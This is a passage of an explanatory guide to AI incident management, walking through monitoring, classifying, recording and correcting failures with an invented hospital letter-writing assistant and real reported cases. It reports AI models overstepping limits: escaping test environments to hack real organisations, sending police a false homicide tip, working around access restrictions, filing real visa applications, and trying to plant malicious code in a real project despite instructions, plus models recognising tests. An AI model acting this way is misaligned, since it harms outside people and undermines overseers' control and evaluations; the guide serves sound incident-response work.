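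Microsoft's monitors did much better. Only 11.0% of the generative AI incidents they reported were false alarms, though the share was lower, at 3.8%, for the other services. These figures don't show how often the monitors wrongly flagged good outputs. Such monitors can track totals instead of single outputs. One raised an alert when more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour, which seldom happens to a healthy service. Tracking totals is a good way to catch a broken connection, but it would not reveal one wrong dose among thousands of correct ones.

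The provider also needs to know how many faults its monitor misses. Reading random unflagged outputs hardly helps. The sensitive monitor leaves only 10 faults among about 990,000 unflagged outputs, so a sample of 1,000 would have a 1% chance of containing any. Testers can instead feed outputs with known errors to a copy of the monitor and count how many it flags, though this covers only the kinds of error they thought of.

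### Incident, near miss or neither

Once staff confirm that a failure is real, they need to classify it. It is an incident if it contributed to harm or broke a limit, and a near miss if it could easily have done either. Any other failure goes on the list of faults to correct.

A limit here means a rule about what the system may do, such as never sending a letter without a signature. A pass mark doesn't count as a limit, because if it did, every wrong dose that a doctor corrected before signing would be an incident.

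These invented cases show how the hospital would sort them:

| Event | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only 94% of drafts list the medicines correctly, and doctors correct the rest before signing | Performance deficiency, no incident | The planned review worked |
| A signed letter denies a penicillin allergy, and a pharmacist who happens to know the patient refuses to dispense the drug | Near miss | Only luck prevented harm |
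| The patient takes the penicillin and develops a severe rash | Incident | The letter contributed to harm |
| The scheduling agent, which may book but not cancel, cancels a scan, and a nurse rebooks it within minutes | Incident | The agent broke a limit, although nobody was harmed |

The first decision is often provisional. A patient who took penicillin this morning may develop a rash next week. If no harm has appeared yet, staff can enter "harm not yet known" and a date to check again, rather than "near miss".

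### How severe it is

A severity scale tells staff how quickly to act. This is a simple one for the invented hospital:

| Level | Harm | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | None, or extra work for staff | The letter gives the ward's old telephone number | Within a week |
| 2, moderate | Temporary harm that needs little treatment | The letter omits a painkiller, and the patient spends a weekend in pain | Within two working days |
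| 3, serious | Lasting injury or a return to hospital | The letter omits a blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke | The same day |
| 4, critical | Death, or serious harm to several people | Several patients receive penicillin despite a recorded allergy | At once; switch off the affected function |

Staff should rate both the harm that occurred and the worst harm that could easily have occurred. The pharmacist's case scores 1 for actual harm but 4 for potential harm, because an allergic reaction to penicillin can kill. The higher rating should determine the response while the fault is still active. If the hospital rated only actual harm, it could take a week to respond while the assistant kept denying allergies.

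The scale should state which end is worse, because Microsoft's severity levels run the other way, with the lowest number for the greatest impact. Level 1, the least severe, also needs a deadline, because in Microsoft's data engineers left low-severity AI incidents open the longest.

### One incident or many

The renamed allergy field affected 32 letters, which the invented hospital could count as 32 incidents, one for each patient, or as one incident with a single cause. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, along with how to decide when an incident begins and ends. Without a common rule, a hospital that counts patients will look far more dangerous than one that counts causes.

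A workable rule is to open one record per cause and list every affected patient in it. The provider can then see how many faults it has to correct and how many patients each one affected. If staff don't yet know whether two wrong letters have the same cause, they can open two records and link them later. If a fault returns after a correction, staff should open a new record and link it to the old one, since the return means the correction failed.

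The invented incident began with the first wrong letter on 14 May, and the pharmacist telephoned on 16 May. Recording both dates shows that the fault went unnoticed for two days. The incident ends when staff have corrected the last wrong letter and warned the people who received it, which may be well after the software works again. When the same fault affects 20 hospitals, each can keep its own record while the provider opens one that links them all.

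### Control incidents in the US guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on a different kind of failure, in which an AI agent does something nobody told it to do. According to Johnson, the advice followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

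The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to change the term but left the legal definitions unchanged. Elsewhere, the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but the agencies' advice concerns agents that companies already train and test.

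NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Set technical limits on what agents can do<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Test the monitors and keep them secure |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit the damage and stop the unwanted activity |
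| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Publish information about the incident |

The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also suit deployers. Several would help the hypothetical hospital once it uses a scheduling agent. Under the first practice, for example, the agent should have only the access its task requires, and staff should be able to stop it quickly. The second includes drills and a way for outsiders to report problems.

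A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the agent's task or ensuring human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

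An event is a control incident if the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident if a computer system or its information is the target. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction, the event is both. An unauthorised payment by an agent may be only a control incident. An attack that exploited EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft's office assistant, would be a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the assistant would be following the attacker's hidden instructions.

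The cybersecurity definition of an incident also includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, some of which would be only near misses under the control definition. A security team that applies its usual definition to agents will therefore count more incidents than the agencies would.

The assistant falsely denied the allergy while doing its assigned task, so that error is not a control incident. The scheduling agent's cancellation could be one, if the hospital considers it significant. A hospital that recorded only control incidents would miss most of the harm that a letter-writing assistant can do.

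Under the second practice, organisations should also establish severity scores, but the agencies leave a common scale to future work. Other US guidance is also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces IR 8621, a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the work. In an abstract NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul of the cloud company Amazon Web Services argued that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans.

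### Whether to log near misses

Near misses can expose a fault before it hurts anyone. Suppose a fault makes the invented assistant send one dangerous letter a week, and one in 50 of these letters harms a patient. A hospital that records only harm would wait almost a year, on average, for its first evidence of the fault, while one that also records near misses could have evidence within weeks if somebody notices the letters. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk fields include near misses in their monitoring, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

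The main objection to documenting every correction is the volume of paperwork. If doctors at the hypothetical hospital correct something in 20% of its 40,000 drafts a year, and each correction takes ten minutes to document, they will spend about 1,300 hours a year on forms. Most of the forms would describe trivial errors, and doctors who have to fill them in may stop reporting the serious ones.

Vague criteria are harder to deal with. Deciding whether an event "could readily have become an incident" or was "reasonably foreseeable" takes judgment, and a cautious nurse will report events that a hurried surgeon ignores. A rise in reported near misses may mean that the system has got worse or that staff have become more willing to report. A manager who rewards wards for reporting few near misses will probably get fewer reports but not fewer errors.

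The hospital can keep most of the benefit by writing individual records only for near misses that could have caused level 3 or 4 harm and that no planned safeguard stopped. A program can count the remaining corrections from the event log, which already contains each draft and the signed letter. If doctors catch a dangerous error during their planned review, a named pharmacist should still see it, because the doctors will not catch every such error.

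A near-miss form needs only the date, the letter number, what could have happened and what prevented it. To make the sorting more consistent, two staff members can separately classify the same 30 past events, discuss any they disagree on, and add those to the instructions as examples.

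## Writing the incident record

After the pharmacist's call, the invented ward needs a full record of the near miss because it could have killed a patient. Someone who was not there should be able to tell from the record what happened, whom it affected and how sure the writer was of each point.

### Facts, effects and cause

The writer first records what the system received, what it did and which version was running, most of which is in the event log. The effects on people come next, and the cause comes last. A writer who begins with "the database update broke the allergy field" will tend to collect evidence about the database, and may never ask why the assistant turned an empty reply into a denial. Sidhu and colleagues follow this order in their proposed reporting template, and tell reporters to describe observable behaviour first, without causal explanations.

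Each entry also needs a label showing how certain it is. "Known" means the writer can point to evidence, such as a log entry. "Estimated" means the writer worked it out indirectly and names the basis. "Unknown" means nobody has found out yet.

On 16 May, staff on the invented ward know that this patient took no penicillin and that the letter said the patient had no allergy. They estimate from the time of the database update that the fault began on 14 May. They do not know whether any other patient has taken penicillin. If the writer left that box empty, a reader could conclude that nobody had. Sidhu and colleagues provide these three options (known, estimated and unknown) for the dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage.

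### Four dates

The record needs four separate dates, shown here for the invented case:

| Date | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | 14 May, first wrong letter | Staff know which letters to check and which version was running |
| Detected | 16 May, pharmacist's call | The gap since 14 May shows how well the monitoring works |
| Others told | 16 May, provider; 17 May, the other patients' family doctors | Until then, these people could do nothing to prevent harm |
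| Ended | 19 May, software repaired; 23 May, last letter corrected | The hospital can work out how long patients were at risk |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents does not specify which of the two end dates to enter. In their template, the end date is the day the system returned to normal, which here would be 19 May, four days before staff corrected the last letter.

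Forms can also omit when others learned of the incident. The template by Sidhu and colleagues automatically records the submission time but has no field for when the affected people heard. A hospital could file its report the same day, wait a month to call its patients, and still appear to have responded promptly.

### Four templates compared

An organisation can base its form on existing work. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed components for a mandatory reporting system that would also cover near misses. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) introduces a draft form that providers of high-risk systems would use to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues compared these three before writing their own.

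| Field | OECD | CSET | Commission's draft form | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Timeline | Timeline | Start, detection and end, undefined | Start, detection and end, each defined; automatic date of submission |
| System | Context of use, degree of autonomy, whether several systems interacted | System cards, model cards and datasheets (descriptions of the data) | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Name and version of each model; intended and actual use; tools, autonomy and known limitations |
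| Harm | Core types, such as physical, environmental and financial, with severity | The same, plus how often it occurs, whether anyone can remedy it and whether people could opt out | Core types, with severity | Seven named types and "other"; economic damage |
| People affected | Many groups, such as children, trade unions and businesses | Affected individuals and organisations | Mainly users | Separate counts of users and non-users |
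| Cause | Direct cause or contributing factor; categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error; free text on data, model and system | Detailed categories | What went wrong and the likely cause | Free text and nine boxes, one of them "unknown" |
| When the cause is due | From the start | From the start | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Suspected factors first, fuller analysis in later reports |

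The forms differ mainly because their answers will be used for different purposes. The European Commission wants authorities to detect risks early and act quickly. Its draft form serves to prompt further investigation, so a serial number and a short description are enough. A concerned official can use them to find the product and demand the remaining details.

A researcher who wants to know whether overreliance plays a part in many incidents cannot contact every company, so each report must already record this, using the same categories. The OECD and CSET forms suit this purpose better, but they include questions about causes that the reporter may only be able to guess at when filling them in. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on which purpose an incident report should serve.

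A hospital may have to fill in more than one of these forms, so its internal record should contain the information required for all of them. This means adding the serial number and the affected groups to the facts it already collects. Shortening a full record for an authority is much easier than reconstructing a missing version number a year later.

### Fixed categories and free text

Checkboxes make incident reports easy to compare. If 300 hospitals each tick "overreliance" or leave it blank, a researcher can compare their answers in minutes. If they write free text instead, the researcher has to read 300 accounts that may use different words for the same thing, such as "allergy" and "hypersensitivity". Checkboxes can also remind reporters of factors they might otherwise overlook. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative answers, and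 they suggest naming factors to consider, such as the data, the model, the context of use and failures of governance.

The drawback is that a list contains only what its authors thought of. The list of intended uses in the template by Sidhu and colleagues includes "medical diagnosis" and "content generation". The invented assistant writes letters but doesn't diagnose patients, so the hospital would probably tick "content generation", and a researcher looking for medical incidents under "medical diagnosis" would miss it. Lists also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of technologies drawn up before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

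Two reasonable people may also put the same incident in different categories. The AI Incident Database therefore hosts several classification schemes, although nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

The best compromise is to write a plain account of what happened, then tick the category boxes. Later readers will need a good description if they want to sort the incident into new categories, because the ticked boxes alone don't record what happened in enough detail.

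### First reports and later updates

A first report has to be quick, so it will be largely incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues would ask only for what a reporter can reasonably provide at this stage: the system, how people were using it, the main types of harm, their approximate extent and the suspected causes. Each report carries a label (initial, follow-up or final), and an identification number links it to the others.

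Writers should add updates to the record without overwriting earlier entries, because the first account may be incomplete. On 30 July 2026, for example, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth from January. The first scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator.

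Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If the company had simply replaced "three" with "four", readers might have thought that a new break-in had occurred since July. Each version of a record should therefore state where its writers looked, because readers need that to interpret the number of incidents.

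Open questions also belong in the record. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about these incidents. The office had asked whether anyone had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. An internal record can list each such question with the person who has to answer it and a date.

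### A record of the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers a wider range of behaviour. Claude models had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites
- worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

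In one case, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the company's account and the police response. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds details from Anthropic's report. An outsider could use these accounts to complete the record as follows, leaving blank anything that is not public.

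| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com and submitted it. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty | Known |
| Task | Make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages | Known |
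| Instructions | Never log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive; no general ban on submitting forms | Known in outline |
| Exact model version, settings and full instructions | | Unknown |
| Happened | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. local time | Known |
| Detected | 28 September, by Anthropic | Known |
| Others told | Police: 7 October according to the police, 8 October according to Anthropic. Public: 9 October | Known to within a day |
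| Ended | | Unknown |
| Effect on the police | The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it | Known |
| Which homicide, and effect on the victim's family | | Unknown |
| Why the tip went to spam | | Unknown |
| Suspected cause | The model seems to have been producing example content for its task, and its instructions did not rule out forms | Estimated by Anthropic |
| Response | Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations, built a tool that blocked all the described cases in tests, and is changing its training | Known |

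The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The separate dates show that 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before Anthropic noticed anything, and nine passed afterwards. Quicker notification could have saved at most nine days, so most of the improvement has to come from monitoring. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its own test logs, so the evidence was there long before anyone noticed it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) also separates the episode into several "clocks".

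The nine days are still hard to justify. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review. But the police needed only the date and the text to find the tip, and a detective might have been acting on it in the meantime. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records once Anthropic told them about it.

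The two notification dates may both be right, since Bot Mutiny cites a report that the company contacted the police on 7 October and met them the next day. A record should include both dates and the source of each. ABC News also quotes the model's tip as "during that same time period", while Bot Mutiny's version omits "same". The difference doesn't matter here, but one word could matter in a dispute about a drug dose, so an investigator should attach a copy of the original form.

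The end date is blank because it is unclear what would count as the end. The model's action took only a moment, but Anthropic could have sent more such forms until it cut off internet access, and the false tip stayed in the website's records until at least October.

Recording the cause also takes care. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That explanation fits another case from the report, in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real form when the copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in May and August, and the department processed none of them, Hoefer writes. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) credits the New York Times for the agency's name and the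 number of applications. The published accounts of the Philadelphia case describe no obstacle, so a record that gave "persistence" as the cause would be wrong.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". This seems true of the tip, as far as anyone knows, but it depended on a spam filter stopping the tip, and the police have not explained why the filter did so. If the tip had got through, it could have taken up an investigator's time or raised a family's hopes. A careful writer would record that possibility alongside the actual effect.

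### Common faults

Writers need the version later more often than any other detail, and it is the hardest to recover. Suppose a record reads only "the assistant gave the wrong dose of warfarin", and the provider has released three versions since. An engineer cannot reproduce the error or tell whether a newer version already corrects it. The writer should copy the versions of the software, the model and the instructions from the event log on the first day, before anyone deletes the log. In the Philadelphia record, "Claude Haiku 4.5" identifies only the model, and the gap in the instructions mattered as much as the model did.

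Writers under pressure also tend to state the cause as a fact. An entry such as "The database update caused the false allergy statement" may be right, but nobody has tested it on the first morning. A better entry would read "Suspected cause: the database sent an empty allergy field. Basis: log entry for letter L-20731. Not yet tested." Hoefer points out that a candid record can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, which makes the record useless to engineers. Dated entries marked "suspected" are safer than vague or falsely certain ones, because they show what the writer did and did not know at the time.

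Harm to people who never used the system is easy to leave out. Doctors use the invented assistant, but it can injure their patients, so a form that counts only harmed users would omit a patient's death. The Philadelphia tip had no user in the ordinary sense, but it could have hurt the victim's relatives, the investigators and anyone the false description led them to suspect.

Some writers record only who was at fault. "Doctor D-118 overlooked the allergy line" is true in the invented case, but it gives a technician nothing to correct, and colleagues who read it will hesitate to report their own mistakes. The writer could instead write: "The draft stated 'No known allergies'. The screen gave no warning that the database had returned an empty field. The doctor signed after seven minutes." The record still includes the doctor's part, and the provider can see that the screen needs a warning.

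## Finding the cause, correcting the error and testing the correction

The incident record at the invented hospital lists an empty allergy field as the suspected cause of the false letter, with the note "Not yet tested". The hospital and the provider first have to stop the assistant from producing more such letters. Then they have to test the suspected cause, correct the fault and check that the correction works.

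### Limiting the damage and keeping the evidence

Staff can limit the damage without knowing the cause. The hypothetical hospital can stop the assistant from writing the allergy line and have doctors type it themselves, or stop using the assistant for a few days.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes how the institute's security staff noticed, on 28 July 2026, unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test. AI agents were acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its investigation found that agents had acted against real targets in 10 of the test's 122 runs.

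A hasty repair can destroy evidence. If a technician at the invented hospital changes the allergy field back to its old name, the letters will be right again, but it will be harder to find out why the assistant reported no allergies when it received an empty reply. The technician should first save the log entries, the settings and the patient's file as it stood when the doctor asked for the draft. It also helps to keep a test copy of the system with the fault still in it.

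### Reproducing the failure

Investigators try to reproduce a failure under conditions they control. If they succeed, they know which conditions are sufficient to cause it, and they have a test for the correction.

Ordinary software usually fails every time it receives the same bad input, but a language model may handle the same file correctly 49 times and get it wrong the 50th time.

Suppose the invented assistant once wrote that a patient's blood thinner had been permanently stopped, when the surgeon had only paused it. A technician runs the same file 20 times and gets 20 correct letters. If the error occurs in 2% of runs, the chance of 20 correct letters is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the technician has learned very little. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once is:

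*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail. For 2%, this gives 149 runs. For 0.2%, it gives about 1,500.

The same number of runs applies after the correction. If the error still occurred in 2% of runs, 149 clean runs in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so they rule out that rate with 95% confidence. They don't rule out a 1% rate, which would still give 149 clean runs 22% of the time. Testers need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a correction has halved the rate from 2% to 1%.

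Technicians can reduce the number of runs they need by looking for conditions that make the failure more common. If the invented assistant makes the error in 30% of runs when the surgeon's summary is missing from the file, nine runs are enough to see it, and the missing summary is a clue to the cause. The final test still has to use the original file, because a correction might work only on the altered one.

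If the failure never recurs, testers should write "no error in 149 runs of the original file with assistant 2.5" rather than "could not reproduce", which might mean somebody tried twice.

### Narrowing down the cause

If the system used to work, investigators can compare the last good version with the first bad one. If 16 changes separate them, investigators test the version in the middle, keep the half that must contain the fault and repeat, which takes four rounds instead of 16.

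Random failures make this less reliable. One wrong letter proves that a version has the fault, but a version with no wrong letters may still have it. With 149 runs per version and a 2% failure rate, a faulty version has a 5% chance of producing no wrong letters, and the chance of missing the fault at least once in four rounds could reach about 19%. With 228 runs, the chance falls to 1% per round.

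In the allergy case, comparing versions of the assistant would have found nothing, because the change was in the hospital's database. The comparison therefore has to include everything connected to the system, and the provider needs the hospital's change record as well as its own.

A fault tree helps when several things had to go wrong together. It starts with the failure and splits it into conditions, showing whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough. For the invented letter, it might look like this:

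- A signed letter denies a recorded allergy. This requires all of the following:
  - The allergy does not reach the model, either because the connection times out (0.1% of letters) or because the database stores the allergy under a name the assistant does not recognise (0.2%).
  - The assistant writes "No known allergies" instead of leaving a gap (90% of such letters).
  - The doctor signs without noticing (50%).

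About 6,000 of the hospital's 40,000 letters a year concern patients with an allergy. In about 18 of them, the allergy would not reach the model. The assistant would deny the allergy in 16 of those letters, and doctors would sign eight of the 16. This estimate comes from multiplying the percentages, which assumes the conditions are independent. If the database times out most often on busy days, when doctors also read less carefully, the true number of signed errors is higher.

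The tree also helps investigators choose a correction. Fixing the field name removes one reason for a missing allergy, while software that stops the draft whenever the allergy is missing guards against both. A fault tree contains only the causes somebody thought of, so investigators should test it against the evidence.

One way to do this is a replay, in which investigators run a recorded case again and change one condition. The technician in the invented case replays letter L-20731 as follows:

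| Condition changed | False denials in 200 drafts |
|---|---|
| None: the allergy field is empty | 184 |
| The field contains "penicillin" | 0 |
| The field is empty, but the instructions no longer demand an entry under every heading | 10 |

The missing allergy and the instructions both contributed to the error, so repairing the database connection would remove only one cause. Better instructions alone are not enough either, since 10 denials remained.

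### AISI's replays of its own incident

In the most serious run of AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

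The model had called its targets "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation of its behaviour with replays.

During long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the history of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added information, such as the fact that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A separate program without internet access simulated the replies from websites and tools, so the model could not harm anyone. The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt a real person.

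With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an interval of about 4% to 30%).

Mistaken identity cannot be the whole cause, because the model attacked even in situations where it identified the harm in its own answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. As evidence, they cite invalid arguments from the model that all supported continuing. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers think training that favours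 finishing tasks may cause this, but they could not test the idea without details of the training.

The replays are limited evidence about causes. The researchers added facts in random bundles, so the results don't show what any single fact did. They came closest to changing only one condition with the instruction not to attack. Replays also work only if the model treats them like the original situation. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often.

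### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

An investigation is much harder when several faults are active at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a case, which affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models and extent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Requests went to servers configured for much longer texts, and the answers got worse | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | New routing from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September |
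| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions; obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August; Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no percentage given | Rollback on 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token, a word or part of a word | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; possibly some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no percentage given | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3; later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

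The routing fault got worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange usually went there too, so one customer could be badly affected while another noticed nothing. The average share of misrouted requests doesn't show this unevenness. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%.

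Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase to a change made that day. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random decline.

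Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and releases the change to a small group first. None of this caught the faults. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept its test scores up, and Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If 0.8% of requests in a 1,000-question test had gone to the wrong server and all of them had failed, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 percentage points, well within the range that chance alone produces in a test of that size.

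Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine many of the exchanges they needed in order to reproduce the faults.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed the token selection fault, a deeper error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same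 request could fail once and then succeed.

Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient, and added tests for unexpected characters. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and it promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also planned tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

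Anthropic never reproduced the token selection fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. That was reasonable, since the change was suspect and easy to undo. A record of the case should still list the cause on Sonnet 4 as suspected.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | A recent change caused the fault | Old errors return, and users lose later improvements |
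| Filter or software check | A program can recognise the error or the condition that leads to it | It misses errors in unfamiliar forms and may block good outputs |
| New instructions | The model misunderstands what people want | The model may not always follow them |
| Retraining | The error is widespread and comes from the model itself | It is slow and can change any of the model's behaviour |
| Narrower use | The system fails for one group or task | Those users lose the function, and staff have to enforce the limit |

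A provider can combine corrections. In the invented allergy case, the hospital immediately narrows its use of the system, and the provider then adds the software check for missing allergies.

New instructions are a weak safeguard against serious harm, as AISI's 3 runs in 25 illustrate, but they are tempting because anyone can write them in minutes. AISI put its instruction in the summary, and notes that such limits would often be in the system's main instructions or the user's request, where the result might differ.

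### Comparing results before and after

For a regression test, suppose the invented provider runs its old and new versions on the same 1,000 discharges and checks the medicines lists:

| | New version correct | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 918 | 22 | 940 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 958 | 42 | 1,000 |

The score rose from 94.0% to 95.8%. McNemar's test assesses whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the letters on which both versions did equally well and compares the 40 corrected errors with the 22 new ones:

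χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) ≈ 5.2

If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02). An exact calculation gives about 3%. If the provider had treated the results as coming from two different groups of patients, *p* would have been about 0.07. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more sensitive, because difficult files are difficult for both.

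Someone still has to read the 22 new errors, because McNemar's test treats all errors alike and a few of the new ones could be dangerous. Some of the 22 may also be due to random variation, so the tester should run each affected file several times with both versions. Files that fail only with the new version show what the correction broke.

The new version still scores below the 98% pass mark. If engineers used the 60 failures to design the correction, they need to measure the final score on new letters.

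*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. On the same 300 patients, it detected 44.6% of those with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%.

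The published McNemar test gives *p* = 1.00, which seems odd because version 2 did better on both measures. The test probably compared how often each version reported the disease, which the percentages imply was 63 times each. The percentages also imply that version 2 corrected eight errors and made two new ones. A test of those figures gives a *p* of about 0.11, so chance remains a plausible explanation for the improvement.

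The developers mainly wanted to show that version 2 was not much worse than version 1. They had decided in advance to accept a loss in detection of up to 10 percentage points. The interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, which ruled out a loss that large. A 10-point loss would have meant missing about eight more of the 83 patients with the disease, so a hospital should ask how the developer chose its margin as well as whether the update passed.

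Retesting is also less reliable when a model can recognise a test. In a separate set of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

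### The change record and the return to service

The change record should let a later engineer understand the correction, check it and undo it. This is the invented provider's entry for the allergy case:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | Incident 12: letter denied a penicillin allergy |
| Change | A missing allergy reply now stops the draft and warns the doctor; previously the assistant continued |
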